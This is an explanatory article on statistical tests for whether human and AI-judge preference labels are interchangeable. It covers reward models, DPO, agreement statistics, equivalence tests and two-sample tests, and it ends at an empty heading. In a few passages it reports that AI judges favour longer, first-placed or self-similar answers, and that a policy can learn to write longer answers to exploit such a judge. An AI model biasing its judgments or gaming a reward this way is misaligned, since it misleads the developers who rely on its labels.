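# Statistical tests for whether two sources of preference labels are interchangeable

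## Preference labels, the models trained on them, and what interchangeable can mean

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeler judged better. Developers of large language models collect these labels in bulk and use them late in training to steer a model toward answers that labelers favor. A source of labels can be one person, a pool of paid workers, a group of specialists, or an AI judge, which is a language model that produces labels. Sources differ in price, speed and expertise, so developers often want to replace one with another. Two sources are interchangeable if replacing one with the other changes a stated outcome by no more than a stated margin. The choice of outcome matters because two sources can match on one outcome and differ badly on another.

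### From one pair to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The labeler preferred GPT-4's answer, which is more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label does not record the reason for the choice. A labeler who cares about accuracy and one who simply likes long answers would give this pair the same label but disagree on other pairs.

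A source that labels the same pair many times might not always choose the same response. The label probability, written g, is the chance that a source prefers the first response in a pair. For a pool of people, g reflects both disagreement between people and each person's inconsistency. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses separate label probabilities for humans and an AI judge, and refers to any difference between the two as bias.

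To train on labels, most developers assume that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the label probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding five points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so labels carry information only about score differences.

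A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where A is now the response that the labeler preferred. If the labeler preferred the Ramaphosa answer and the network scores it one point above the Zuma answer, the loss is 0.31. If the network scores it one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the Zuma answer's.

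The reward model then stands in for the labelers. The policy, meaning the language model under training seen as a probability distribution π over responses, answers prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that drifts too far can end up producing text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate, so the training objective includes a penalty for moving:

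maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, y is a response from the policy and π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best policy under the penalized objective has a known form: π₀(y|x) multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for r gives β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's score from the other's. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

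loss = −log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)] )

At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer, with β at 0.1. The loss falls to 0.63, and the policy implies a probability of 0.53 for this pair's label. Training continues in the same direction and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

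Neither loss has a variable for who gave the label. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model implicitly assumes that all annotators share a single preference mechanism. If a developer changes the source of the labels but keeps the prompts, responses and training method, the only thing that changes in the formula is which response is in A's place.

### Why developers swap sources

Price is an obvious reason to replace human preference labels with labels from an AI model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that, as of 2026, a human label costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. At those prices, labeling 100,000 pairs costs at least $100,000 with humans and less than $1,000 with an AI model.

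Speed matters too, partly because preference labels work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, and become less useful as that model changes. According to Lambert, a labeling company under a typical contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early ones. An AI judge can label as many pairs as the developer can pay for, as soon as the responses exist.

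Some swaps replace one group of people with another to gain expertise. In September 2025, xAI laid off 500 of the people who helped train its chatbot Grok while announcing a tenfold increase in specialist tutors for fields such as medicine and finance. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) gives the pay for AI tutor roles as $45 to $100 an hour. Specialists may know more than the generalists they replace, but they may also have different preferences, and their labels will reflect both differences.

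Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias remains, and a policy can learn it as readily as anything else in the data. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Academic comparisons find that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

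### Four meanings of interchangeable

Claims that one source can replace another rest on at least four different conditions.

| Meaning | What has to match | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal agreement | How often each source's labels match those of a reference panel | Agreement statistics; tests for replacing an annotator |
| Equal labels on every pair | The label probability g, pair by pair | Two-sample tests, which can expose a mismatch; equivalence tests on label probabilities, which can bound an average one |
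| Equal labels within groups | The label probability within each group of prompts and of people | Models of annotator disagreement; tests within groups |
| Similar trained models | The behavior of models trained on each source, within a margin | Experiments that train on each source |

Equal agreement is the easiest condition to check, and several methods for vetting AI annotators rely on it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well the AI judge and the omitted person each match the remaining annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three doctoral students classified texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models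 also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the students, which is stronger evidence of interchangeability than similar average agreement. However, the task was to apply a written codebook, and choosing the better of two responses depends more on taste.

Agreement with a panel also doesn't establish who is right. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of essay grading, a language model could replace one human rater on most criteria without lowering agreement among the raters. According to its discussion, however, agreement can rise because the model replaced the only rater who had graded a response correctly.

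Two sources can agree equally well with a panel even when their labels differ on every pair. An example uses four pairs, two about coding and two about medicine, each with the panel's verdict and a made-up label probability from each source.

| Pair | Panel prefers | g, human pool | g, AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding 1 | First | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Coding 2 | Second | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Medicine 1 | First | 0.6 | 0.9 |
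| Medicine 2 | Second | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The human pool matches the panel with probability 0.9 on each coding pair and 0.6 on each medical pair, an average of 0.75. The AI judge matches it with probability 0.6 on each coding pair and 0.9 on each medical pair, so its average is also 0.75. Correcting for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does, would not distinguish the two sources, because both choose the first response half the time. But their label probabilities differ by 0.3 on all four pairs. A reward model that fitted the human pool exactly would put a gap of 2.2 points between the coding responses and 0.4 between the medical ones, while one that fitted the AI judge exactly would put 0.4 between the coding responses and 2.2 between the medical ones.

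AI judges differ from people in systematic ways. Xia and colleagues list known tendencies of AI judges to favor longer answers, answers in the first position, and models similar to themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models by the overlap in their mistakes and found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A judge's overall agreement rate with people can be fairly high even when its errors are concentrated on one kind of response.

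Having the same label probability on every training pair is a much stronger condition. If two sources meet it and draw each label independently, their datasets follow the same distribution, and so do the models trained on them, apart from randomness in training. The condition is hard to check because most pairs receive one label or a handful, far too few to estimate g for each pair separately. In practice, a tester has to pool pairs and accept a margin.

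Pooling pairs within a group can hide a difference between the sources. In the table above, the average g on coding prompts is 0.5 for both sources because the better response comes first in one pair and second in the other. A comparison within groups therefore needs a rule for which response counts as first, such as the longer one or the one the panel prefers. If the panel's preferred response counts as first, the coding averages become 0.9 and 0.6, so the sources clearly differ.

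An AI judge can match a pool of people on every pair and still not match groups within the pool. Suppose half of the pool prefers a response with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The pool's label probability is then 0.6, so a judge at 0.6 matches the pool exactly but differs from each half by 0.3. This may be fine for a developer who wants the pool's average verdict. But a developer who wants to know what either half prefers can't use the judge as a substitute, and no judge with a single label probability could match both halves.

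Most developers care most about whether the two sources produce similar trained models. Testing this requires choosing a behavior, such as the rate of false answers or the average length of a response, and a margin for how much it may differ between the models. Sources with different labels may still produce models within the margin if training barely responds to the differences. Small but consistent differences may also add up to a large change in behavior. Agreement figures are not enough to determine which happens in a given case. That requires an argument about how training responds to labels, or an experiment that trains a model on each source.

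### What a hypothesis test can show

Whichever condition a tester picks, the data are only a sample. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI judge favors longer responses as often as a human pool does. Each source labels its own random sample of 100 pairs from the same collection. The humans choose the longer response in 55 pairs and the judge in 62.

A conventional test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Here it is about 0.31. Researchers customarily call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this difference is not significant.

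The large p-value does not show that the two sources favor length equally. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −7 to 21 percentage points. If the true gap were seven points, the test's power, its chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when that difference exists, would be only about 17 percent. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this misreading of a large p-value among 25 common misinterpretations. It also shows that several non-significant results can together be evidence of an effect. For example, five studies with p = 0.10 each give a combined p-value of 0.01.

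Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, nearly all of which based the claim on a non-significant result. No test can establish that a difference is exactly zero, but a tester can check whether it is smaller than a margin set beforehand. The null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the tester tries to reject it. The usual method, the two one-sided tests procedure, amounts to checking whether a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

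Suppose the developer had declared a margin of ten points. With 100 pairs per source, the 90 percent interval runs from −4 to 18, so the data support neither a difference nor equivalence. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives a similar medical example, in which a comparison of heart rates in two small groups gives p = 0.28 but the data cannot rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute.

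If each source labels 2,000 pairs and the percentages stay the same, the difference becomes highly significant, and the 90 percent interval narrows to between 4.4 and 9.6 points. The judge does favor length more than the humans do, but the gap is within the declared margin of ten points. A test cannot establish whether that margin was sensible, because that depends on what the labels are for. Narrower margins also require more observations. By Lakens's figures, a comparison of two averages with 80 percent power needs 70 observations per group for a margin of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 for a margin of a tenth.

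All of these calculations assume that the observations are independent. If five people supplied all 2,000 human labels, their personal habits would affect the result far more than the calculations account for. The problem is worse for trained models, because a developer who trains one model on each source has a sample of one per source, no matter how many test prompts the two models answer. The developer needs replicate runs, which repeat the same training with a different random seed, to estimate how much two models would differ even if their labels came from the same source.

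## What agreement statistics measure and what they miss

A simple way to check a new source of preference labels is to have it label pairs that people have already labeled and count the matches. The share of pairs on which two labelers give the same label is their raw agreement, and some of it is due to chance. Two labelers who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs on average, and if they choose at random among three options, including a tie, they will agree on a third. A raw agreement of 70 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement guessing would produce.

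### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two labelers, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that several well-known coefficients share this formula and differ only in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa calculates it from how often each labeler chooses each response. If one labeler chooses the first response with frequency p and the other labeler chooses it with frequency q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

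If two labelers agree on 70 percent of pairs and each chooses the first response half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40. If two other labelers agree on 85 percent of pairs but each chooses the first response 90 percent of the time, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. The second two have a kappa less than half as large even though they agree more often.

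This is the prevalence problem, and it can be severe in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88 percent, but 52 of those were approvals, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that shared approvals and shared rejections were about equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The low value is still a reason for caution, because the examiners issued nine rejections between them but rejected the same dog only once.

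Gwet's AC1 handles lopsided data differently from kappa, using a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes rarer. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) is a study of search results in which human annotators gave one kind of "yes" only 11.8 percent of the time. For the same labels, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

Preference data can mostly avoid the problem. If a developer randomizes which response comes first, the better one will be first about half the time, and a labeler who judges by content will choose "first" on about half of the pairs. Expected agreement is then 0.5 (it is enough for one of the two labelers to be balanced), and the formula reduces to:

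kappa ≈ 2 × observed agreement − 1

The annotators in Schmidt and colleagues agreed on 72.1 percent of their picks. The shortcut gives 0.44, close to the published kappa of 0.42.

Randomizing the order of the responses can change kappa without changing any judgments. Suppose the labelers in the 85 percent example usually chose the first response because it always came from a stronger model. If the developer shuffles the order and the labelers keep their verdicts, they still agree on 85 percent of pairs, but kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.70. If the labels are then recorded by model name instead of position, kappa falls back to 0.17. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MT-Bench, a dataset of human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers. In 26 comparisons of Alpaca-13B with GPT-3.5 where the human labelers were unanimous, GPT-4 as a judge matched their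 verdict 85 percent of the time. The chance-corrected agreement was −0.05, because people had preferred GPT-3.5 in 92 percent of those comparisons.

### More than two labelers

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several labelers. For each pair of responses, it takes every possible couple of labelers and computes the share who agree. If n₁ labelers choose the first response and n₂ the second, out of n in total, that share is:

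[n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Observed agreement is the average agreement over all pairs. Expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all labels that favor the first response.

In *PADMÉ* (2026), a work on testing evaluators of AI agents, three annotators labeled 150 pairs. They were unanimous on 77 and split two to one on the other 73. A unanimous pair counts as 1 and a split pair as 1/3, because only one of the three possible pairings of annotators agrees. The average agreement is 0.68, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.35 if the labels are balanced. An average like this can hide large differences between annotators. In this case, Cohen's kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.12 to 0.63.

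Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement, the average distance between two labels for the same item, with expected disagreement, the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. With two possible labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is 0.350 for the 150 pairs in *PADMÉ*. On a graded scale, the tester can make the distance between "much better" and "slightly better" smaller than the distance between opposite verdicts. Alpha also works when each person has labeled only some of the items. These properties suit crowdsourced data, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses alpha in its test for replacing a human annotator.

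### How much people agree about preferences

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, computed alpha among human annotators for 20 datasets. Agreement was high when people named the object in a photograph and very low for most kinds of preference.

| Dataset | What people judged | Alpha among humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | Which object a photograph shows | 0.88 |
| MultiPref | Which chatbot response is better, and how strongly | 0.28 |
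| T2I-DPO | Which generated image is better | 0.12 |
| Vibe-Arena | Which web landing page is better | 0.12 |
| SOMOS | Quality of synthetic speech, on a five-point scale | 0.05 |
| T2V-Preference | Which generated video is better | 0.04 |
| TTS-Preference | Which synthetic voice sounds more natural | 0.01 |

Other studies of text preferences give values close to MultiPref's. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators relabeled existing preference pairs, and alpha was 0.25. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2, another dataset of chatbot responses. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

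Much higher values are possible, but often for a different task. *Omni-Reward* (2025) has an alpha of 0.701. Its annotators were a small group of PhD students who had an explicit written criterion for every comparison, and *Omni-Reward* dropped 15 percent of the samples because the annotators could not reach a consensus. A judge that does well on such a dataset has not been tested on the pairs on which people disagree most.

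Low agreement can have causes other than carelessness, and disagreement from those causes can be informative. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Preferences about answer length contributed to 38 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14 and 24 percent.

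Alpha also describes how well individuals agree, which is different from how clear the pool's preference is. If a pair has label probability g, two people drawn at random from the pool agree with probability g² + (1 − g)². With randomized order, chance agreement is one half, so kappa between individuals is twice the average agreement minus one, which equals the average of (2g − 1)² over all pairs. If the pool prefers one video to the other with probability 0.6 on every pair, kappa is 0.04, the same as the alpha for video in the table. But T2V-Preference has 74 to 90 labels per pair, and a majority of 80 such people would pick the favored video about 96 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single label.

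### The human ceiling

Researchers often score an AI judge by its accuracy against the majority vote of several people. Omar and colleagues point out that individual people also disagree with the majority, so the best score a judge could reach depends on the task. An accuracy of 65 percent could therefore be excellent on one task and terrible on another.

Whether a judge's agreement rate with human labels is good depends on how much people agree with each other. Suppose each annotator prefers the same response in a pair with probability 0.7, and three of them vote. Their majority picks that response 78 percent of the time. A fourth annotator matches the majority 61 percent of the time, and a judge that always picks the more popular response matches it 78 percent of the time. A judge that scores 65 percent therefore does better than a typical person, and no judge can be expected to exceed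 78 percent. If the probability is 0.95 instead, the fourth annotator scores 94 percent, and a judge at 65 percent is far worse than a person.

The person compared with the judge has to be left out of the majority vote. When g is 0.7, someone whose own vote is among the three would match the majority 79 percent of the time, because that vote helps decide the result. The judge's vote isn't counted, so the comparison would make the judge look worse than it is.

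Disagreement between people can limit how often a judge matches real preference labels. The new annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* matched the original labels 59 percent of the time, and Bai and colleagues had reported 63 percent agreement with their own annotators in 2022. A judge that matched such labels 62 percent of the time would look barely better than chance, but it would match them about as often as another person would.

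A judge can also agree with people more than they agree with one another and still label differently from them. If the pool's label probability g is 0.7 on every pair, kappa between two people is 0.16. A judge that always picks the pool's favorite matches a single human label 70 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.40. The judge therefore has higher agreement than a human annotator, but it fails the stricter standard of equal label probabilities on every pair, because it picks the favorite with probability 1 and the pool does so with probability 0.7.

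### Agreement where people are certain

Elangovan and colleagues show how an overall agreement figure can hide a judge's mistakes. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people labeled each item for whether one sentence follows from another. Alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the human majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The model seems to match human performance across all items, but not when the items are split by how much the people agreed.

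| MNLI items | Alpha among humans | Alpha, model and human majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Fewer than four of five people agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The model looks far better than the people on the contested items and worse on the unanimous ones. Part of this pattern comes from the method. Human agreement on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, though a sixth person would sometimes have dissented too. The comparison also sets single human labels against a majority label, which is less noisy. But the model's error rate on unanimous items is informative even without a comparison to people. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the model gave a different label on 20 percent of the items where all five people had agreed, and few of those disagreements can be matters of taste.

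By contrast, it is hard to detect a bad labeler using contested items. If two people choose different responses, a coin flip will always match one of them. In simulations by Elangovan and colleagues, even a random labeler could appear to agree with the human majority better than people agreed with each other when enough items were uncertain.

The same thing can happen with preferences. In 36 MT-Bench comparisons of Claude-v1 with GPT-3.5, alpha was 0.40 among people and 0.54 between GPT-4 and the human majority. But GPT-4 matched the majority on 76 percent of the 21 contested comparisons and only 57 percent of the 14 unanimous ones. Fourteen comparisons are too few to conclude much about GPT-4, which did much better on unanimous comparisons of other models, but the difference shows why testers should report agreement separately for clear and contested pairs.

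### The same number of errors, with a different effect

Suppose people have labeled 1,000 pairs of responses in random order, preferring the longer response in 600 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Two AI judges label the same pairs, and each disagrees with the people on 250. One judge's disagreements are spread randomly across the pairs, while the other's all occur where people preferred the shorter response.

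| | Errors where people prefer the longer response (600 pairs) | Errors where people prefer the shorter response (400 pairs) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with random errors | 150 | 100 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Judge with a length bias | 0 | 250 | 75% | 0.50 |

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on each judge's labels, and each model fits its judge's choices in both groups of pairs. When a judge's errors are random, the response that people prefer wins 75 percent of the time in both groups, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1 points. The gap is smaller than it would be without errors, but the ranking is correct, and more labels would make the estimate more precise.

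The length-biased judge always agrees with people when they prefer the longer response, but when they prefer the shorter one, it still picks the longer one in 250 of 400 pairs (62.5 percent). For those pairs, the reward model learns to score the worse response about 0.5 points higher, and more labels from the same judge would only make that mistake more certain.

Recording the labels as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second" barely helps reveal the bias. Kappa becomes 0.49 for the judge with random errors and 0.42 for the biased one, a difference few readers would find alarming. Splitting the pairs makes the bias obvious, since the biased judge agrees with people on 100 percent of one group and 37.5 percent of the other, but testers would make that split only if they thought to check length.

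Elangovan and colleagues attribute this limitation to the statistics' original purpose, which was to measure the reliability of human labelers, whose random errors show up as disagreement when someone repeats the work. A language model tends to repeat its errors when it labels the same items again, so a judge can be highly consistent and still wrong. Since AI judges tend to favor longer answers, the case in the second row of the table is a realistic worry.

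If the human labelers favored length over accuracy, a judge that did the same would agree with them more often than an accurate judge would. Artstein and Poesio warn about this kind of shared prejudice.

### When two sources rank systems alike

Researchers who use labels to compare finished systems often check only whether two sources put the systems in the same order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both sources rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A tau of 0.90 means both sources rank 95 percent of the pairs the same way.

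In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined whether GPT-4's labels could replace human labels for ranking search systems. These labels record whether a document is relevant to a query, so they are not preference labels. Across five years of a public search competition, the tau between rankings based on GPT-4's labels and rankings based on human labels was between 0.80 and 0.90 on one standard quality measure, and between 0.62 and 0.85 on another. Agreement was usually worse among the best systems, which matter most to anyone trying to improve on them, and some systems' positions differed by more than 40 places between the two rankings.

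The two sources also gave different results about which differences between systems were statistically significant. Of the pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels, 54 to 94 percent did under GPT-4's labels, depending on the year and the quality measure. GPT-4 had labeled many more queries, which gives a test more power. With equal numbers of queries, the range was still 36 to 72 percent.

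Otero and colleagues count these cases as false positives, which is probably too harsh, because two systems that human labels fail to separate may still differ. The human and GPT-4 labels also covered different queries, so some of the mismatch may come from the queries rather than the labelers. Newer work suggests that some of the differences detected only by model labels are real. Schmidt and colleagues built a metric from a language model's judgments that separated 63.5 percent of system pairs on one benchmark, against 34.1 percent for the benchmark's human labels. They then had people grade the results without knowing which system had produced them. In 185 comparisons, exactly one of the two metrics favored the system that these people preferred. It was the new metric in 72.4 percent of those comparisons, against about 53 percent expected by chance.

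A close match between overall scores is weak evidence that individual labels match. Elangovan and colleagues compared judges on 38 MT-Bench pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 53 percent of pairs, Claude 3 Sonnet in 45 percent, and GPT-4 as a judge in 74 percent. Sonnet came closer to the human win rate, but it matched the human majority on only 50 percent of the pairs, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4 as a judge. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, but each one still adds a wrong label to the training data.

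A consistent bias can also stay hidden. The length-biased judge from the example above could rank a set of chatbots correctly if their answers were all of similar length, but a policy can learn to write longer answers during training.

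## Tests that ask whether two sets of labels differ

Two sources can agree equally well with a panel of people and still give different labels, so a tester may want to compare the sources directly with a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of data come from the same distribution, and a small p-value is evidence that they do not.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, designed such a test for comparisons between pairs of items. The items could be sports teams, types of sushi or, for preference labels, responses. With d items, the first source's label probabilities form a table P with d rows and d columns, in which the entry p_ij is the chance that this source prefers item i to item j. A table Q holds the second source's probabilities. The null hypothesis is P = Q, meaning that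 the sources have the same label probability on every pair. The alternative is that the root-mean-square difference is at least some size ε:

√(average of (p_ij − q_ij)² over all entries) ≥ ε

This difference is 0.3 if the sources differ by 0.3 on every pair, or if they differ by 0.6 on a quarter of the pairs and match on the rest. In preference data, a response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, so most of the table would be empty, but the test works equally well on a plain list of pairs.

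### How the test works

Suppose each source labels every pair k times, choosing the first response X times and Y times respectively. An obvious measure of the difference is the squared gap between X/k and Y/k, added up over all pairs. But noise makes that sum positive even when the sources are identical. If both sources choose at random and label a pair twice, the squared gap averages 0.25. Rastogi and colleagues use a statistic that corrects for this. When both sources give k labels per pair, it is:

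T = sum over pairs of (k/2) × [ X(X − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + Y(Y − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2XY/k² ]

The first fraction is the chance that two different labels, drawn at random from the first source's k labels, both favor the first response. It averages p². The second fraction averages q² and the third averages 2pq, so the bracket averages (p − q)², which is zero when the sources match.

When each source labels a pair twice, the pair adds 1 to T if each source gives the same answer both times but the two sources choose opposite responses. It subtracts 0.5 if each source chooses each response once. Every other outcome adds nothing. If the two sources have the same label probability, the second outcome is exactly twice as likely as the first, so T averages zero.

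To decide whether T is large enough to reject the null hypothesis, the tester can use a permutation test. For each pair, the tester pools the labels from both sources and randomly reassigns them, keeping each source's number of labels the same. The tester then recomputes T and repeats the process thousands of times. If the sources have the same label probabilities, the real assignment of labels is as likely as any shuffled one. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

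In the earlier coding and medicine example, the human pool and the AI judge differed by 0.3 on every pair. If each source labeled 100 such pairs twice, this test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The smallest squared difference that the test can reliably detect is of order 1/(kd). For a list of m pairs, it is of order 1/(k√m), so it shrinks slowly as pairs are added. With two labels per pair from each source and label probabilities near one half, the test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.33 with 100 pairs, or 0.10 with 10,000 pairs. Measuring every label probability separately would take far more labels, on the order of log(d)/ε² per pair instead of 1/(dε²).

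Rastogi and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the label probabilities, no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The limit still applies under the mild assumption that each source has a ranking of the items and that in every pair the higher-ranked item wins at least half the time. The Bradley-Terry model is much more restrictive and might allow a better test. For that model, they rule out only tests that detect squared differences smaller than order 1/(kd^1.5), so they leave open whether a better test exists.

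### The limit with one label per pair

The statistic needs at least two labels per pair from each source, because X(X − 1) is always zero when a source labels a pair once. Rastogi and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that no test, whatever statistic it uses, can reliably tell the sources apart if each source gives at most one label per pair and the tester assumes nothing about the label probabilities.

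The proof uses two sources whose label probabilities differ by 0.5 on every pair. The first tosses a fair coin each time it labels a pair, so its label probability is always 0.5. The second always gives the same label to the same pair, so its label probability is 0 or 1. Its labels follow no pattern across pairs, as if a single coin toss had fixed the label for each pair.

With one label per pair from each source, no test can distinguish the opinionated source from a coin. Each source chooses the first response about half the time, and the two agree on about half of the pairs, as two coins would. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because each new pair comes with a new arbitrary opinion. For any test, the chance of a false alarm when both sources are coins and the chance of missing the opinionated source add up to 1, as they would for a test that ignored the data.

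A second label on each pair makes the difference obvious. The opinionated source gives the same label both times on every pair, while the coin lands the same way twice on only about half of them. The chance that a coin would match its first label on ten pairs in a row is less than one in a thousand.

A non-significant result from a dataset with one label per pair therefore can't rule out even a difference of 0.5 on every pair. A developer planning this kind of test would do better to collect two labels on each of 5,000 pairs than one on each of 10,000. The extra labels cost almost nothing with an AI judge. With a human pool, a pair's two labels should come from different people, since asking the same person twice measures only that person's consistency.

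Some existing datasets suit one comparison but not another. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each with two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4-Turbo. These labels are enough to compare the experts with the non-experts without modeling assumptions, but the same kind of comparison with GPT-4-Turbo would need at least one more GPT-4-Turbo label per pair.

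Proposition 4 is a worst-case result, and many differences are easy to see with one label per pair. If a judge picks the longer response in 90 percent of pairs and people do so in 55 percent, a simple count will show the difference. But the count works only because the tester guessed that the difference was related to length. Completely arbitrary opinions also matter less for training, since a reward model can't use them to predict preferences about new responses.

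### Results on ratings, football and sushi

Rastogi and colleagues' first real dataset comes from six experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers in each. The workers did tasks such as guessing ages from photographs, counting spelling mistakes and judging advertising taglines. Randomly selected workers compared items in pairs, and the rest gave each item a number, which the researchers converted into comparisons. The test found a difference between the 2,017 direct comparisons and the 1,671 converted ones, with p = 0.003. The p-value may be somewhat too small, because many workers supplied several comparisons and the shuffling treated these as independent. Still, the result suggests that the form of the question is part of the source, so labels from people who choose between responses may not be interchangeable with labels from the same pool of people giving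 scores.

The second dataset covers four European football leagues in the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons. The test found no sign that the teams' relative strength had changed (p = 0.971), but it had little data. Two teams meet only twice a season, the researchers left out draws, and a pairing contributes to T only if both games had a winner in both seasons. By a rough estimate, about 170 of some 500 pairings qualified, enough to detect a root-mean-square difference of about 0.3.

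In the third dataset, 5,000 people ranked the same ten popular kinds of sushi, and another 5,000 ranked ten kinds chosen from a list of 100. The test found differences between men and women, between people over and under 30, and between people from the east and the west. Because the comparisons in one person's ranking are related, the researchers shuffled whole rankings instead of single comparisons. A developer comparing two pools of annotators should likewise shuffle annotators rather than individual labels. Otherwise a few prolific annotators with unusual tastes could produce a small p-value on their own.

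### Using a classifier to find a difference

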